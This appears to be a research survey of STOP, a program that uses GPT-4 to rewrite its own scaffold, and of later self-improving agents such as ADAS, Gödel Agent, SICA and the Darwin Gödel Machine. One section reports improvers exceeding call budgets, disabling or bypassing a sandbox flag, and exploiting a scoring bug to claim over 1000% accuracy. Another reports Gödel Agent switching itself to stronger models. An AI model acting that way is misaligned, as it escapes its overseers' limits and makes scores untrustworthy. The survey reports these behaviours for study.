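# The influence of Eric Zelikman's Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) on later self-improving agents

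## How the Self-Taught Optimizer works and what it found

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) is a program that rewrites its own code using a large language model. Eric Zelikman, Eliana Lorch, Lester Mackey and Adam Kalai, most of them then at Microsoft Research, published it in October 2023. The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4. STOP does not change the language model's weights. It changes only the scaffold, which is the code that prompts the model, gives it tools and combines its outputs. Several later agents also rewrite their own code, and some of them keep an archive of earlier versions, whereas STOP keeps a single program.

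### Background

By 2023 researchers had written many scaffolds by hand. Tree of Thoughts has a model explore branching lines of reasoning, while other scaffolds have the model write a short program and run it to get the answer. These scaffolds often improved results without further training the model. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started from the observation that designing a scaffold is itself an optimization problem. Because a scaffold is a program and language models can write programs, a model can do some of the designing. Earlier tools such as Promptbreeder used a model to improve prompts, but they worked inside a fixed scaffold designed by a person.

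STOP also draws on recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself and the improved system makes the next improvement. The British mathematician Irving John Good published an early account of the idea in 1965. According to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected such a machine to design better ones.

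Schmidhuber (2003) formalized self-improvement in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. It starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher generates candidate rewrites together with proofs until it proves that making a rewrite now has higher utility than leaving the code alone. The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. The machine must therefore ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove, and Schmidhuber notes that a realistic machine must also find the proof within its limits of time and memory.

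STOP improves itself recursively without requiring proof that a rewrite will help. It tests rewrites and keeps the one with the best score.

### The loop, step by step

Zelikman and colleagues call the program at the centre of STOP an improver. An improver I takes a solution s (a piece of program text), a utility u (a function that gives any solution a score) and a language model L. It returns a new solution:

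s′ = I(u, s, L)

Ideally u(s′) is much higher than u(s). The improver receives the utility as a function it can call and as text, usually source code, that it can paste into a prompt so the model has a description of what counts as better.

STOP also scores each improver by its meta-utility, û, which is the average utility of the solutions the improver produces on a set D of tasks. Each task has its own utility function and starting solution.

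û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D

An improver is now a piece of program text with a score, which makes it a valid input for an improver. Giving each improver its own code as the solution yields the recursion:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

The researchers wrote the first improver, I₀, called the seed improver, in about twenty lines of code. It builds a single prompt containing the current solution and the text of the scoring function. The prompt gives the model the role of an expert programmer and instructs it to produce a novel, non-trivial improvement, first as an idea and then as code. The improver sends this prompt several times in one batch, extracts the program from each reply, scores all the programs and returns the best.

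In the first round, the solution inside that prompt is the seed's own source code and the scoring function is the meta-utility. GPT-4 replies with a batch of rewritten improvers. To score one of these, STOP runs it on a task, such as writing a program that solves a certain kind of puzzle. The candidate improver sends its own prompts to GPT-4, gets back puzzle-solving programs and returns one of them, and STOP measures that program's accuracy. In the main experiment, STOP repeated this test five times for each candidate and averaged the results, because GPT-4's replies vary. The candidate with the highest average becomes I₁. In the second round, I₁ receives its own source code and uses its own search method to produce I₂. This nesting requires many GPT-4 calls, about 3,000 per round in each run according to the revised *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2024).

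STOP can change anything inside the improver, including the wording of its prompts, the number of model calls and their temperature (a setting for how random the replies are), and the way it searches among candidates. The language model, the scoring functions and the outer loop that repeats the step T times stay fixed. Unlike a Gödel machine, the seed improver picks the best of the new candidates without comparing them with the program it started from, so a round can end with a worse improver.

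The meta-utility measures how good an improver is at ordinary tasks, and STOP uses it to choose the program that will do the next round of self-improvement. Zelikman and colleagues' intuition is that an improver that is good at improving other programs is probably a good scaffold, and so probably good at improving itself. Their appendix describes a score that would count self-improvement directly. A weighted coin flip decides whether to apply the program to a task or to apply it to itself first and then flip again. STOP did not use this score, which takes more computation to evaluate.

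The appendix also contains a theorem about new tasks. Suppose that someone draws n tasks independently from one distribution. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured average û lies within ε of the true expected score for every improver up to length l, where

ε = √((l · ln|Σ| + ln(1/δ)) / n)

and |Σ| is the number of symbols in the alphabet. The guarantee needs a great many tasks. For improvers of up to 1,000 characters and five tasks, ε comes out above 10, on a scale where scores run from 0 to 1. The case that STOP's improvers work on new tasks therefore rests on experiments.

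### Results on parity and on new tasks

The main experiment used learning parity with noise, a task that is difficult, quick to score and not very well known, so fewer solutions were available online. Each instance consists of ten-bit strings and a secret subset of the ten positions. A string's label records whether it has an odd or even number of ones in the secret positions, and noise flips a few labels. The solving program gets labelled examples and must predict the labels of new strings. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

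With GPT-4, the seed improver scored 61%. For comparison, Zelikman and colleagues ran two other simple improvers ten times each. One made a single attempt at an improvement without calling the scoring function and averaged 57.7%, or 49.6% counting attempts that ended in errors. The other, a greedy improver, made as many calls as the rules allowed, kept the best solution and repeated this until the budget ran out. It scored 64.2%.

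STOP ran five times with GPT-4. The mean score on 50 held-out instances rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. Scores in individual runs did not always rise, partly because the model's replies are random and partly because an improver that is better at parity is not necessarily better at rewriting itself. When GPT-4 rewrote the improver, its prompts contained only placeholders where the parity task would go, so it could not write parity tricks directly into the improver. Selection could still have favoured improvers that happened to suit parity.

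To test whether the gains carried over, the team took one of the better improvers, from a four-round run, and applied it unchanged to five other tasks. The first column of scores below gives the score of each task's starting solution.

| Task | Starting solution | Seed improver | Improved improver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| String grid distance (a programming-contest problem) | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
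| Modified quadratic assignment (placing facilities at locations) | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut (splitting a network to cut as many links as possible) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improved version won on all five tasks, by 1.5 to 54 points. This is the paper's best evidence that the loop found something general, but it comes from a single improver that the team had picked because it did well. That improver also requests three batches of candidates, each at a different temperature, while the seed requests one, so some of the gain may come from the extra samples. The greedy baseline suggests that using more of the budget adds roughly three points over the seed on noisy parity, but the team reported no such baseline for the five transfer tasks.

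The mean score fell over the rounds with two weaker models: GPT-3.5, an older and smaller OpenAI model, and Mixtral, an open-weight model. Only 12% of 25 GPT-3.5 runs produced an improvement of at least 3%. GPT-3.5 started with a higher score than GPT-4, 65% to 61%, because GPT-4 more often wrote elaborate parity solvers that ran out of time. But GPT-3.5 struggled to rewrite the improver. Zelikman and colleagues found that its ideas were generally reasonable, but the code it wrote was often simplistic or wrong.

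One of GPT-3.5's failures is relevant to the choice of score. It sometimes proposed an improver that randomly replaced strings in a few lines of whatever program it received. A short parity solver often still worked afterward, so the improver could get a decent score. But the improver's own code was longer, and the same procedure damaged it in the next round. In other runs, most proposals did harm, an improver that returned its input unchanged by mistake scored highest, and progress stopped there.

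The team used dated model versions so that others could repeat the work. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the main one, gpt-4-0314, as shut down on 26 March 2026, so outsiders can no longer easily rerun the GPT-4 experiments.

### The search strategies GPT-4 proposed

The most common strategy was beam search, which keeps a short list of the best solutions so far and tries to improve each of them. This resembles Tree of Thoughts, although the training data of this GPT-4 version ended in September 2021, well before that method appeared. Genetic algorithms, which create new solutions by mutating and combining old ones, were also common. Many of these were very unlikely to work because they mutated programs by changing random characters. Fewer used the language model to mutate and combine programs, which is far more sensible.

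Other proposals split a program into its functions and improved them one at a time, or treated the choice of what to try next as a bandit problem, in which a gambler divides pulls among slot machines with unknown payouts. GPT-4 also proposed simulated annealing, which accepts some worse solutions early on and fewer later. The improvement step did not select all of these proposals.

The underlying algorithms are old, and GPT-4 had surely come across them in training. Zelikman and colleagues claim novelty only for searching for such ideas automatically and applying them to a scaffold that improves itself. They also noticed that creativity seemed to decline over the rounds. Later changes mostly refined an existing idea, for example by storing scores for reuse. In one run of ten rounds, however, the method of alternating between cautious and adventurous sampling first appeared in the seventh.

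### Broken constraints and false scores

The improvers were supposed to respect limits on calls to the model and the scoring function. At first the team wrote these limits into the seed's prompt but did not strictly enforce them. Most early programs complied, but those that ignored the limits scored better, so the loop selected them. GPT-4 also often dropped the instructions while "simplifying" the prompt. At least one proposed program tried to create a second language-model object with a larger budget. Selecting the highest scorer is enough to favour rule-breaking that raises the score, so this behaviour does not need to be explained by intention.

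The team then measured sandbox violations separately. They added a sandbox flag to the seed, a setting that marks code as running in a restricted environment, and had each model generate 10,000 independent rewrites. Without running the rewrites, they searched the text for two strings, one that switches the flag off and one that executes code directly. One of these strings appeared in 0.42% of GPT-4's rewrites and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's. When the seed carried an explicit warning against changing the flag, the rates were 0.46% and 0.17%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Reasons given in the code comments included efficiency. One program ranked all its candidates outside the sandbox to save time and then rechecked the best of them inside, when any damage would already have happened. The percentages are rough because a text search counts code that might never run and misses subtler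 ways around a sandbox.

A bug in the parity score caused a different problem. The scoring code compared the list of predictions with the list of correct answers, counted the matches and divided by the number of test cases. When some generated programs returned their predictions as an array of an unexpected shape, the code reported an "accuracy" of more than 1000% instead of failing. Such a figure can arise if the code compares every prediction with every answer. With 20 of each, it makes 400 comparisons, and if half of them match, 200 matches divided by 20 test cases gives 1000%. This is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score through a flaw in the scoring rule, and a loop that selects programs by score will keep the program that triggers the flaw.

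### Limits and the case for the research

Zelikman and colleagues name the frozen model as the fundamental limitation. They add that the meta-utility measures an improver only indirectly, through the tasks, and that a bad rewrite can lead to further deterioration. STOP also carries only one improver from round to round, and a population might do better. An improver can keep several candidate solutions internally, as many of those written by GPT-4 did, but the researchers thought that carrying only one improver forward probably still biases the search.

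STOP also needs a scoring function that is cheap to run and possible to describe, which many tasks lack. The team did not use SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues that coding systems must fix. Scoring every proposed improver on many issues would have been too expensive, and scoring it on just one would have been very noisy, because a system either fixes an issue or does not. The team expected falling prices and better small models to make such tests feasible.

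Zelikman's team stated that STOP is not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes, and this was part of their case for publishing it. They did not believe its scaffolds were better than those experts wrote by hand, so they saw little new opportunity for misuse. Scaffolds are also readable code, and the models' crude methods of switching off the sandbox were easy to detect. These reassurances applied to the models of 2023. The team acknowledged that fine-tuning services could let the loop change the model itself, and that they could not easily tell how their findings would carry over to stronger models. In their ethics statement, they judged the research beneficial on balance because it lets people count and inspect unwanted behaviour in the code. They preferred to see such problems with GPT-4 in simplified settings before more powerful models showed them in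 real use.

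## Separate designer or self-editing agent: ADAS and Gödel Agent

In STOP, a program improves its own code. Two systems from 2024 took different approaches. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), a meta agent that never changes writes other agents. Instead of using a separate designer, Gödel Agent keeps the code that solves tasks and the code that makes improvements in one running program, and a language model can edit both.

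### How Meta Agent Search works

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) proposed ADAS as a research area and demonstrated it with one algorithm, Meta Agent Search. Most earlier methods searched for better prompts or better connections among ready-made modules. Meta Agent Search searches for agents written in Python, so in principle it can find any agent a programmer could write.

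The search starts with an archive of hand-designed agents. One has the model reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought), and another has several copies of the model debate the question. Hu and colleagues supply a framework of less than 100 lines that handles model calls and prompt formatting, so the meta agent can define a new agent by writing a single function, "forward", which takes a task and returns an answer.

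In each iteration the meta agent, which runs on GPT-4o, receives a description of the task domain, the framework code, the whole archive with its scores, and an instruction to design an "interestingly new" agent. It replies with its reasoning, a name for the design and the code of the forward function. It then revises this draft twice, checking whether the design differs from those in the archive and whether the code has mistakes. The search program runs the new agent on a set of validation questions. If the code crashes, the meta agent gets the error message and up to five chances to repair it. The new agent then enters the archive with its score, however low.

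ADAS keeps weak agents in its archive because a later design may use their ideas. Hu and colleagues saw this on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer from a few examples how to transform a coloured grid. The best agent writes several candidate programs, collects criticism of each from simulated experts and uses it to refine the programs. The ideas behind this feedback appeared separately, in iterations 5, 11 and 12, and did not produce high scores at first. STOP discards any design that loses its round, so later designs cannot draw on its ideas.

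### Results, and a test of the archive

Hu and colleagues ran 30 iterations in each of four domains, at about $300 per domain. To save money, they ran the task agents on the older GPT-3.5. On grade-school maths problems in several languages, the best discovered agent answered 53.4 ± 3.5% correctly, against 39.0 ± 3.4% for the best of seven hand-designed agents. On reading comprehension, the F1 scores, which measure overlap with the correct answer, were 79.4 ± 0.8 and 65.8 ± 0.9. The gains were much smaller on MMLU, which mixes questions from many subjects (69.6 ± 3.2% against 65.9 ± 3.2%), and on graduate-level science (34.6 ± 3.2% against 31.6 ± 3.2%), and the intervals overlap in both cases. The team attributed these smaller gains to GPT-3.5 lacking the knowledge the questions require, which a better scaffold cannot supply.

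Some of the designs also worked on other tasks. An agent that the search found on the multilingual maths problems scored 69.5% on GSM8K, another set of school maths problems, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-designed agent. The maths agents also beat the hand-designed ones on reading comprehension, but not on science.

The intervals above account for the limited number of test questions but not for variation between repeated searches, which is a bigger source of uncertainty. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, repeated the whole search three times with the same kinds of models and varied what the meta agent could see. In one condition it saw all earlier designs, as in the original. In another it saw only the seven starting agents, so it could not learn from its own discoveries. In the third it saw the seven best agents so far. The table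 gives the average scores on held-out questions.

| Domain | Best starting agent | Meta agent sees all designs | Sees starting agents only | Sees the seven best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Maths | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| Multi-task | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| Science | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

In all four domains, the meta agent did worse when shown all its earlier designs than when shown only the starting agents. In maths, the original method gained about three points over the best starting agent, compared with the fourteen Hu and colleagues had gained. El and colleagues recommend showing the best designs, which gave the highest average on the questions used during the search. On held-out questions, however, this did no better overall than showing only the starting agents. The ranking of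 these two approaches is uncertain because there were only three runs, and the maths scores varied by several points between them. Still, the results give little evidence that the archive improved later designs.

In the published version of ADAS, Hu and colleagues also ran the search starting with an empty archive. The maths score rose to 67.5 ± 3.3%, but scores in the other three domains fell. They suggest that the meta agent explored more widely without ready-made patterns. The archive still filled up during the search, so the experiment tests the effect of the hand-designed starting agents, not the value of accumulating discoveries.

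El and colleagues also asked when automated design pays for itself. Suppose that the search costs C₀, that the designed agent costs c per question and answers a fraction p correctly, and that the best existing agent has cost c′ and accuracy p′. After n questions, the designed agent is cheaper per correct answer if

(C₀/n + c) / p < c′ / p′

The search cost C₀ matters less as n grows, but if c/p is higher than c′/p′, the designed agent never catches up. Designed agents usually made more model calls, so this was the common case. Searches broke even only when they showed the designer the starting agents alone, and then only on reading and multi-task questions, after roughly 15,000 questions. The calculation compares the cost per correct answer and gives no extra weight to accuracy, so a user for whom mistakes are expensive could reasonably choose a designed agent anyway.

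### Why ADAS is less recursive than STOP

Write M for the meta agent, Aₜ for the archive and fₜ for the agent written in iteration t. Meta Agent Search then computes

fₜ = M(Aₜ₋₁)

and adds fₜ and its score to the archive. In STOP's rule, Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L), the newest improver writes the next one. In ADAS, M is the same in the thirtieth iteration as in the first. A discovered agent may be excellent at maths, but it never designs anything. Earlier discoveries can help later ones only as examples in the meta agent's prompt, and that is the channel El and colleagues found to be of so little use.

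Hu and colleagues recognised this limit. Under the heading "Higher-order ADAS", they propose as future work that the search could also target the meta agent, since it is an agent too. STOP had already done a version of this. The August 2024 preprint does not mention STOP, and its paragraph on higher-order ADAS cites only work on meta-learning by Lu, Towers and Foerster. The published version cites STOP in that paragraph but still leaves it out of the survey of existing attempts at ADAS.

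That omission is harder to justify. The preprint describes searching for agents in code as an "unexplored yet promising approach", but STOP had searched for scaffolds in code ten months earlier. STOP also has all three parts of an ADAS method as Hu and colleagues define it: a space of possible designs, a way to search it and a way to score the results. STOP's improvers take a program and a scoring function, while the agents in ADAS answer questions, but an improver is also a scaffold that calls a language model. The late citation isn't evidence that STOP shaped the design of Meta Agent Search. The two groups more likely arrived at the same problem separately, though researchers can know a paper without citing it.

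### Gödel Agent

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, removed the fixed designer. They took the name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but dropped the requirement of proof. Their agent consists of a policy π, the code that solves tasks, and a learning algorithm I, the code that decides how to change things. Given a goal g and a score r, one update is

πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g), where rₜ = U(E, πₜ)

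Here U measures how well the policy performs in an environment E, for example on a set of maths problems.

Gödel Agent starts with chain-of-thought as its policy. A language model then chooses among four actions: read the program's code, test the policy, rewrite part of the code, or start another round of improvement. The agent rewrites code by monkey patching, which means replacing functions in a Python program while it runs. It can replace the task-solving function or the functions that handle improvement. The main function calls itself to begin each new round, so that round runs with the edited code.

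Gödel Agent's rule resembles STOP's in that the current improver receives its own code as input and its output includes the next improver. However, STOP's meta-utility rates an improver by the quality of the programs it produces, while Gödel Agent's score rates only the policy, so an edit to the learning algorithm does not affect the score until it leads to a different policy. STOP also tries several candidates in each round and keeps the best one, whereas Gödel Agent makes an edit, observes the result and lets the language model decide whether to undo it.

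Yin and colleagues used the same four benchmarks as ADAS and copied the scores for the hand-designed agents and Meta Agent Search from the ADAS paper. For each benchmark they ran six cycles of up to 30 iterations. The table adds the empty-archive result from the published version of ADAS.

| Domain | Best hand-designed agent | Meta Agent Search | Meta Agent Search, empty archive | Gödel Agent, GPT-3.5 only | Gödel Agent, unconstrained |
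| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading (F1) | 65.8 ± 0.9 | 79.4 ± 0.8 | 73.9 ± 0.9 | 80.9 ± 0.8 | 90.5 ± 1.8 |
| Maths (%) | 39.0 ± 3.4 | 53.4 ± 3.5 | 67.5 ± 3.3 | 64.2 ± 3.4 | 90.6 ± 2.0 |
| Multi-task (%) | 65.9 ± 3.2 | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 68.5 ± 3.3 | 70.9 ± 3.1 | 87.9 ± 2.2 |
| Science (%) | 31.6 ± 3.2 | 34.6 ± 3.2 | 32.7 ± 3.2 | 34.9 ± 3.3 | 55.7 ± 3.1 |

With GPT-3.5, Gödel Agent clearly beat the standard Meta Agent Search only in maths, and Meta Agent Search did at least as well on maths when it started with an empty archive. Results vary so much between repeated searches that these scores do not show that a self-editing agent outperforms one with a fixed designer.

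The unconstrained scores are much higher for a different reason. Yin and colleagues found that on some tasks the agent had rewritten itself to call stronger models, such as GPT-4o, and they attribute most of the gain to this. The column therefore reflects the difference between GPT-3.5 and better models more than the difference between self-improvement methods. No rule forbade the calls, but a system that can edit its own code and is scored on results will tend to acquire more resources if it can. Some of STOP's improvers did the same when they exceeded their call budgets.

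In a robustness test, the team ran 100 optimization trials on the maths benchmark. In 4% the program stopped unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken its own improvement code. Performance dropped temporarily in 92%. Most trials recovered from bad edits, but 14% ended with a policy worse than the simple one the agent had started with. STOP is less exposed to unexpected termination because the model can't change the code of its outer loop.

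Human design also matters more than the paper's aim of eliminating it suggests. Yin and colleagues instructed the agent to reason before acting and gave it an error-handling mechanism. Without the reasoning step, the maths score fell from 64.2% to 50.8%. Without error handling, it fell to 49.4%, below the score of the standard Meta Agent Search.

Gödel Agent's clearest example of free self-modification comes from the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. After failing six times to improve its prompts and model calls, the agent replaced them with an ordinary search algorithm and solved every puzzle. In other runs it changed its own improvement code, adding more detailed error traces and parallel optimization, but the team did not measure whether these edits made later improvements larger.

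### Was Gödel Agent the first?

Yin and colleagues call Gödel Agent the "first self-referential agent based on LLM". They define a self-referential system as one that can analyse and modify its own code, including the parts that do the analysing and modifying. A few lines earlier, they describe STOP in one sentence as a recursive method for writing code in which "the target of improvement was the optimizer itself". By that description, STOP meets their definition, and Promptbreeder had already used "self-referential" in its subtitle in 2023.

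Gödel Agent may well be the first language-model agent to edit its task-solving code and its improvement code together while running. STOP's improver does not act in an environment or solve the benchmark tasks itself, and it cannot change the loop that runs it. The Gödel Agent paper builds on STOP in the sense that it describes the earlier work correctly. It does not say that its update rule came from STOP, and the design it credits is Schmidhuber's. The part it visibly took from recent work is the experimental setup of ADAS.

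### Changing tools during a task

Later work applied self-modification during a task to real software, but let the agent change much less of itself. *LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from mini-SWE-agent, a coding agent of about 100 lines that can only issue shell commands. It adds instructions for writing new tools as Python scripts and, after every step, prompts the model to consider whether another tool would help. For one issue in a library catalogue, the agent wrote a script that displays the catalogue's specialised record format. The agent's main loop stays the same, and the tools do not carry over to the next issue.

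The team tested Live-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench issues that human developers checked. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the agent fixed 75.4% of them, compared with 70.6% for mini-SWE-agent. With Gemini 3 Pro, it fixed 77.4%, compared with 74.2%. In a test on 50 issues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet fixed 62% without tool creation, 64% with the initial instructions alone and 76% with the reminders as well, which suggests that the reminders matter.

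With GPT-5-Nano, a small model, the success rate on the same 50 issues fell from 44% to 14%. Xia and colleagues found that the model misunderstood the purpose of the tools and often got stuck in loops. STOP also depended on a capable model. But Live-SWE-agent resembles STOP less than Gödel Agent does. It never edits the procedure that decides when and how to make a tool, and because it discards its tools, one improvement cannot help produce the next.

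### Different histories of the field

These papers place STOP in different histories, depending on each team's research question. Yin and colleagues, who were interested in recursion, trace a line from Good and Schmidhuber to STOP. El and colleagues, who studied meta agents, name ADAS as their primary reference and mention STOP only in an appendix, where they group it with Promptbreeder and Gödel Agent as examples of recursive self-improvement.

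Xia and colleagues' Live-SWE-agent paper begins its account of self-improving software agents in 2025, with the Self-Improving Coding Agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Its 49 references do not include STOP, ADAS or Gödel Agent. ADAS could still have influenced Live-SWE-agent indirectly through the Darwin Gödel Machine, which all three ADAS researchers also worked on.

Ren, Chen and colleagues give the longest history in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a July 2026 survey co-written by Schmidhuber. They divide self-improving agents into those that update the model's weights and those that update the scaffold. STOP fits the definition of the second group because its model stays frozen. They trace the central idea, an improver that develops along with the system it improves, to Schmidhuber's work from 1987 onward. In their account, language models contributed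 a practical way to search for useful changes, whereas earlier systems had to search through low-level code or network weights.

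## Coding agents that rewrite their own code: SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine

In April and May 2025, two groups published coding agents that edit their own source code. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) came from the University of Bristol and iGent AI. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) came from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI. Like STOP, both use frozen models and change only the scaffold. STOP ran its improvers on small algorithmic puzzles, while SICA and DGM work on real software, including issues from SWE-bench Verified.

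### Why a better coder might be a better self-improver

A coding agent's scaffold is a code repository, so improving the scaffold is a coding task. An agent that gets better at navigating repositories and making correct edits should also get better at editing itself. The same program can then be both the task agent and the meta agent, and each improvement can help it make further improvements.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, hope that gains will compound in this way. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, write more strongly that progress on coding tasks "directly reflects an increase in self-improvement ability". Elsewhere they call this a key assumption, which is more accurate.

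The argument covers only part of self-improvement. A SWE-bench issue describes what is wrong, while an agent improving itself must also decide what to change. Robeyns and colleagues found it hard to get SICA to propose ideas that were both new and workable, and its early ideas often shaped the later ones. A poor idea wasted a long editing session and a full round of testing. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, likewise observe that ordinary coding and self-editing expose different failures. They suggest evaluating an agent's later attempts at self-modification as well as its scores on tasks.

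### How SICA works

SICA starts with an agent that can open and overwrite files, run shell commands and call sub-agents for coding, problem solving and reasoning. A separate language-model process, the overseer, checks the agent about every 30 seconds and can send it a message or stop it.

In each iteration, SICA tests the newest agent on benchmarks and stores its code and results in an archive. The best agent so far then looks through the archive, chooses an improvement and edits its own codebase to produce the next agent. If an edit makes the agent worse, the next iteration can return to an earlier one, which STOP cannot do.

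SICA's utility combines accuracy, cost and time:

U = 0.5 p + 0.25 (1 − min(1, c/$10)) + 0.25 (1 − min(1, t/300))

Here p is the benchmark score from 0 to 1, c is the cost per problem and t is the time in seconds. SICA halves the utility if the agent runs out of time. The formula gives speed and low cost so much weight that an agent that failed instantly at no cost would get 0.5, the same as one that succeeded just within both limits.

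This score is simpler to compute than STOP's meta-utility, because SICA runs each agent on the problems directly. SICA also produces only one new agent per iteration. Even so, the main run of 15 iterations cost about $7,000 in model fees.

### SICA's results

SICA ran mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used o3-mini for its reasoning sub-agent. On a random sample of 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, its score rose from 17% for the starting agent to 53% at iteration 14. The rise was uneven, with scores of 17, 14, 17, 22, 38, 30, 37, 33, 27, 47, 46, 44, 44, 27, 53 and 51% from the starting agent through iteration 15.

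With 50 problems, some of this unevenness is chance. The standard error of a score p on n problems is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.5 and n = 50, the standard error is about 0.07, or 7 points. The difference between two such independent scores has a standard error of about 10 points. SICA used the same 50 problems throughout, which removes some of the variation between iterations, but the model's replies still vary from run to run.

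The overall rise of 36 points is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But we cannot tell from the data whether the agents at iterations 14 and 15 were better than those at iterations 9 to 12, which scored 44% to 47%. The 53% is also the highest of 16 noisy scores, so it probably somewhat overstates the agent's true performance. A single attempt at each of 50 problems can only give an even percentage, so scores such as 17% and 53% must rest on a slightly different count, which makes the error estimate approximate.

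Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that their five-minute limit probably lowered the starting scores, and that much of the early gain came from faster file editing. At first the agent could only overwrite whole files, but it soon wrote tools for editing parts of them. At iteration 9 it added a tool that finds where a Python program defines a name. Scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, rose much less, from 65% to 71%.

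In a separate run, SICA improved little on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The agent averaged 76% across the two tests, while the o3-mini model alone, at high reasoning effort, scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA. The main agent often passed the question straight to its reasoning sub-agent, and the team suspects that some of the added reasoning steps interrupted the model's own reasoning. A scaffold can give a model tools that it lacks, but it helps less on questions the model already answers well.

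Robeyns and colleagues write that STOP, unlike SICA, is not a general-purpose coding agent, because it cannot take on arbitrary software engineering tasks, and that it was tested only on algorithmic problems. This distinction is fair, and Zelikman and colleagues had left open-ended coding to future work because of the cost of scoring. Robeyns and colleagues compare SICA's main loop to the one in ADAS, except that SICA draws the meta agent from the archive instead of keeping it fixed.

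### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The DGM takes its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine and from Darwinian evolution. It tests changes to its code instead of requiring proof that they help, and it keeps a growing archive of agents from which new ones can branch. The first agent in the archive has only two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each new agent goes through five steps.

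1. **Choosing a parent.** The DGM picks an agent at random from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. An agent with score α and n working children has the weight

   w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

A childless agent that solves 50% of tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as a childless agent that solves 20%. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, their chances are about equal.

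2. **Diagnosing a failure.** OpenAI's o1 model receives the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a software issue.

3. **Self-editing.** The parent treats this issue like any other coding task and edits a copy of its own code.

4. **Staged testing.** On SWE-bench Verified, the new agent first attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two agents, it attempts another 140.

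5. **Archiving.** The DGM adds the new agent to the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score is low.

According to the main text, the parent analyses its own logs, but according to the appendix, o1 does this. A fixed outside model that the agents cannot edit therefore helps decide what to improve. *Hyperagents* (2026) criticises this handcrafted step. The agents also cannot change how the DGM selects parents or maintains the archive.

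The diagnosing model's input also includes the benchmark's private tests, which could let answers leak into the agents. Zhang and colleagues prompt the model for improvements that would work in any repository, and they found no hard-coded solutions when they read the logs and code changes.

### Results and ablations

Over 80 iterations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the DGM's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The team also ran the DGM on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, using o3-mini to attempt the tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the initial agent.

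On the small Polyglot subset that guided the search, the same agent had scored 38.0%, up from 14.0%. The search had therefore partly overfitted to those tasks. The SWE-bench result has no equivalent check, because its 200 tasks include those that guided the search. The 200 tasks also come from only three Python projects: Django, Sphinx and Astropy.

Many of the changes were ordinary engineering. The best SWE-bench agent can view selected lines, replace a specific piece of text, and try again if its solution is empty or changes only test files. OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks with the same model. The DGM brought a bare agent up to the level of a good human-designed one but did not surpass it.

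To find out which parts of the method mattered, the team removed them one at a time.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot subset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In one version, the first agent makes every edit, like the fixed meta agent in ADAS. This version still achieved about 60% of the full gain on both benchmarks, so most of the improvement did not require recursion. Self-modification added the remaining 10 or 11 points. Another version always uses the best agent, as SICA does, and it did about equally well.

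Without an archive, the system made almost no progress. This version is the closest to STOP, which also carries one program forward. But it is a harsher test because it keeps the latest working agent whatever its score, while STOP generates several candidates in each round and keeps the best.

In the full run, two ancestors of the best agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A search that always built on the current best agent would probably have abandoned that lineage.

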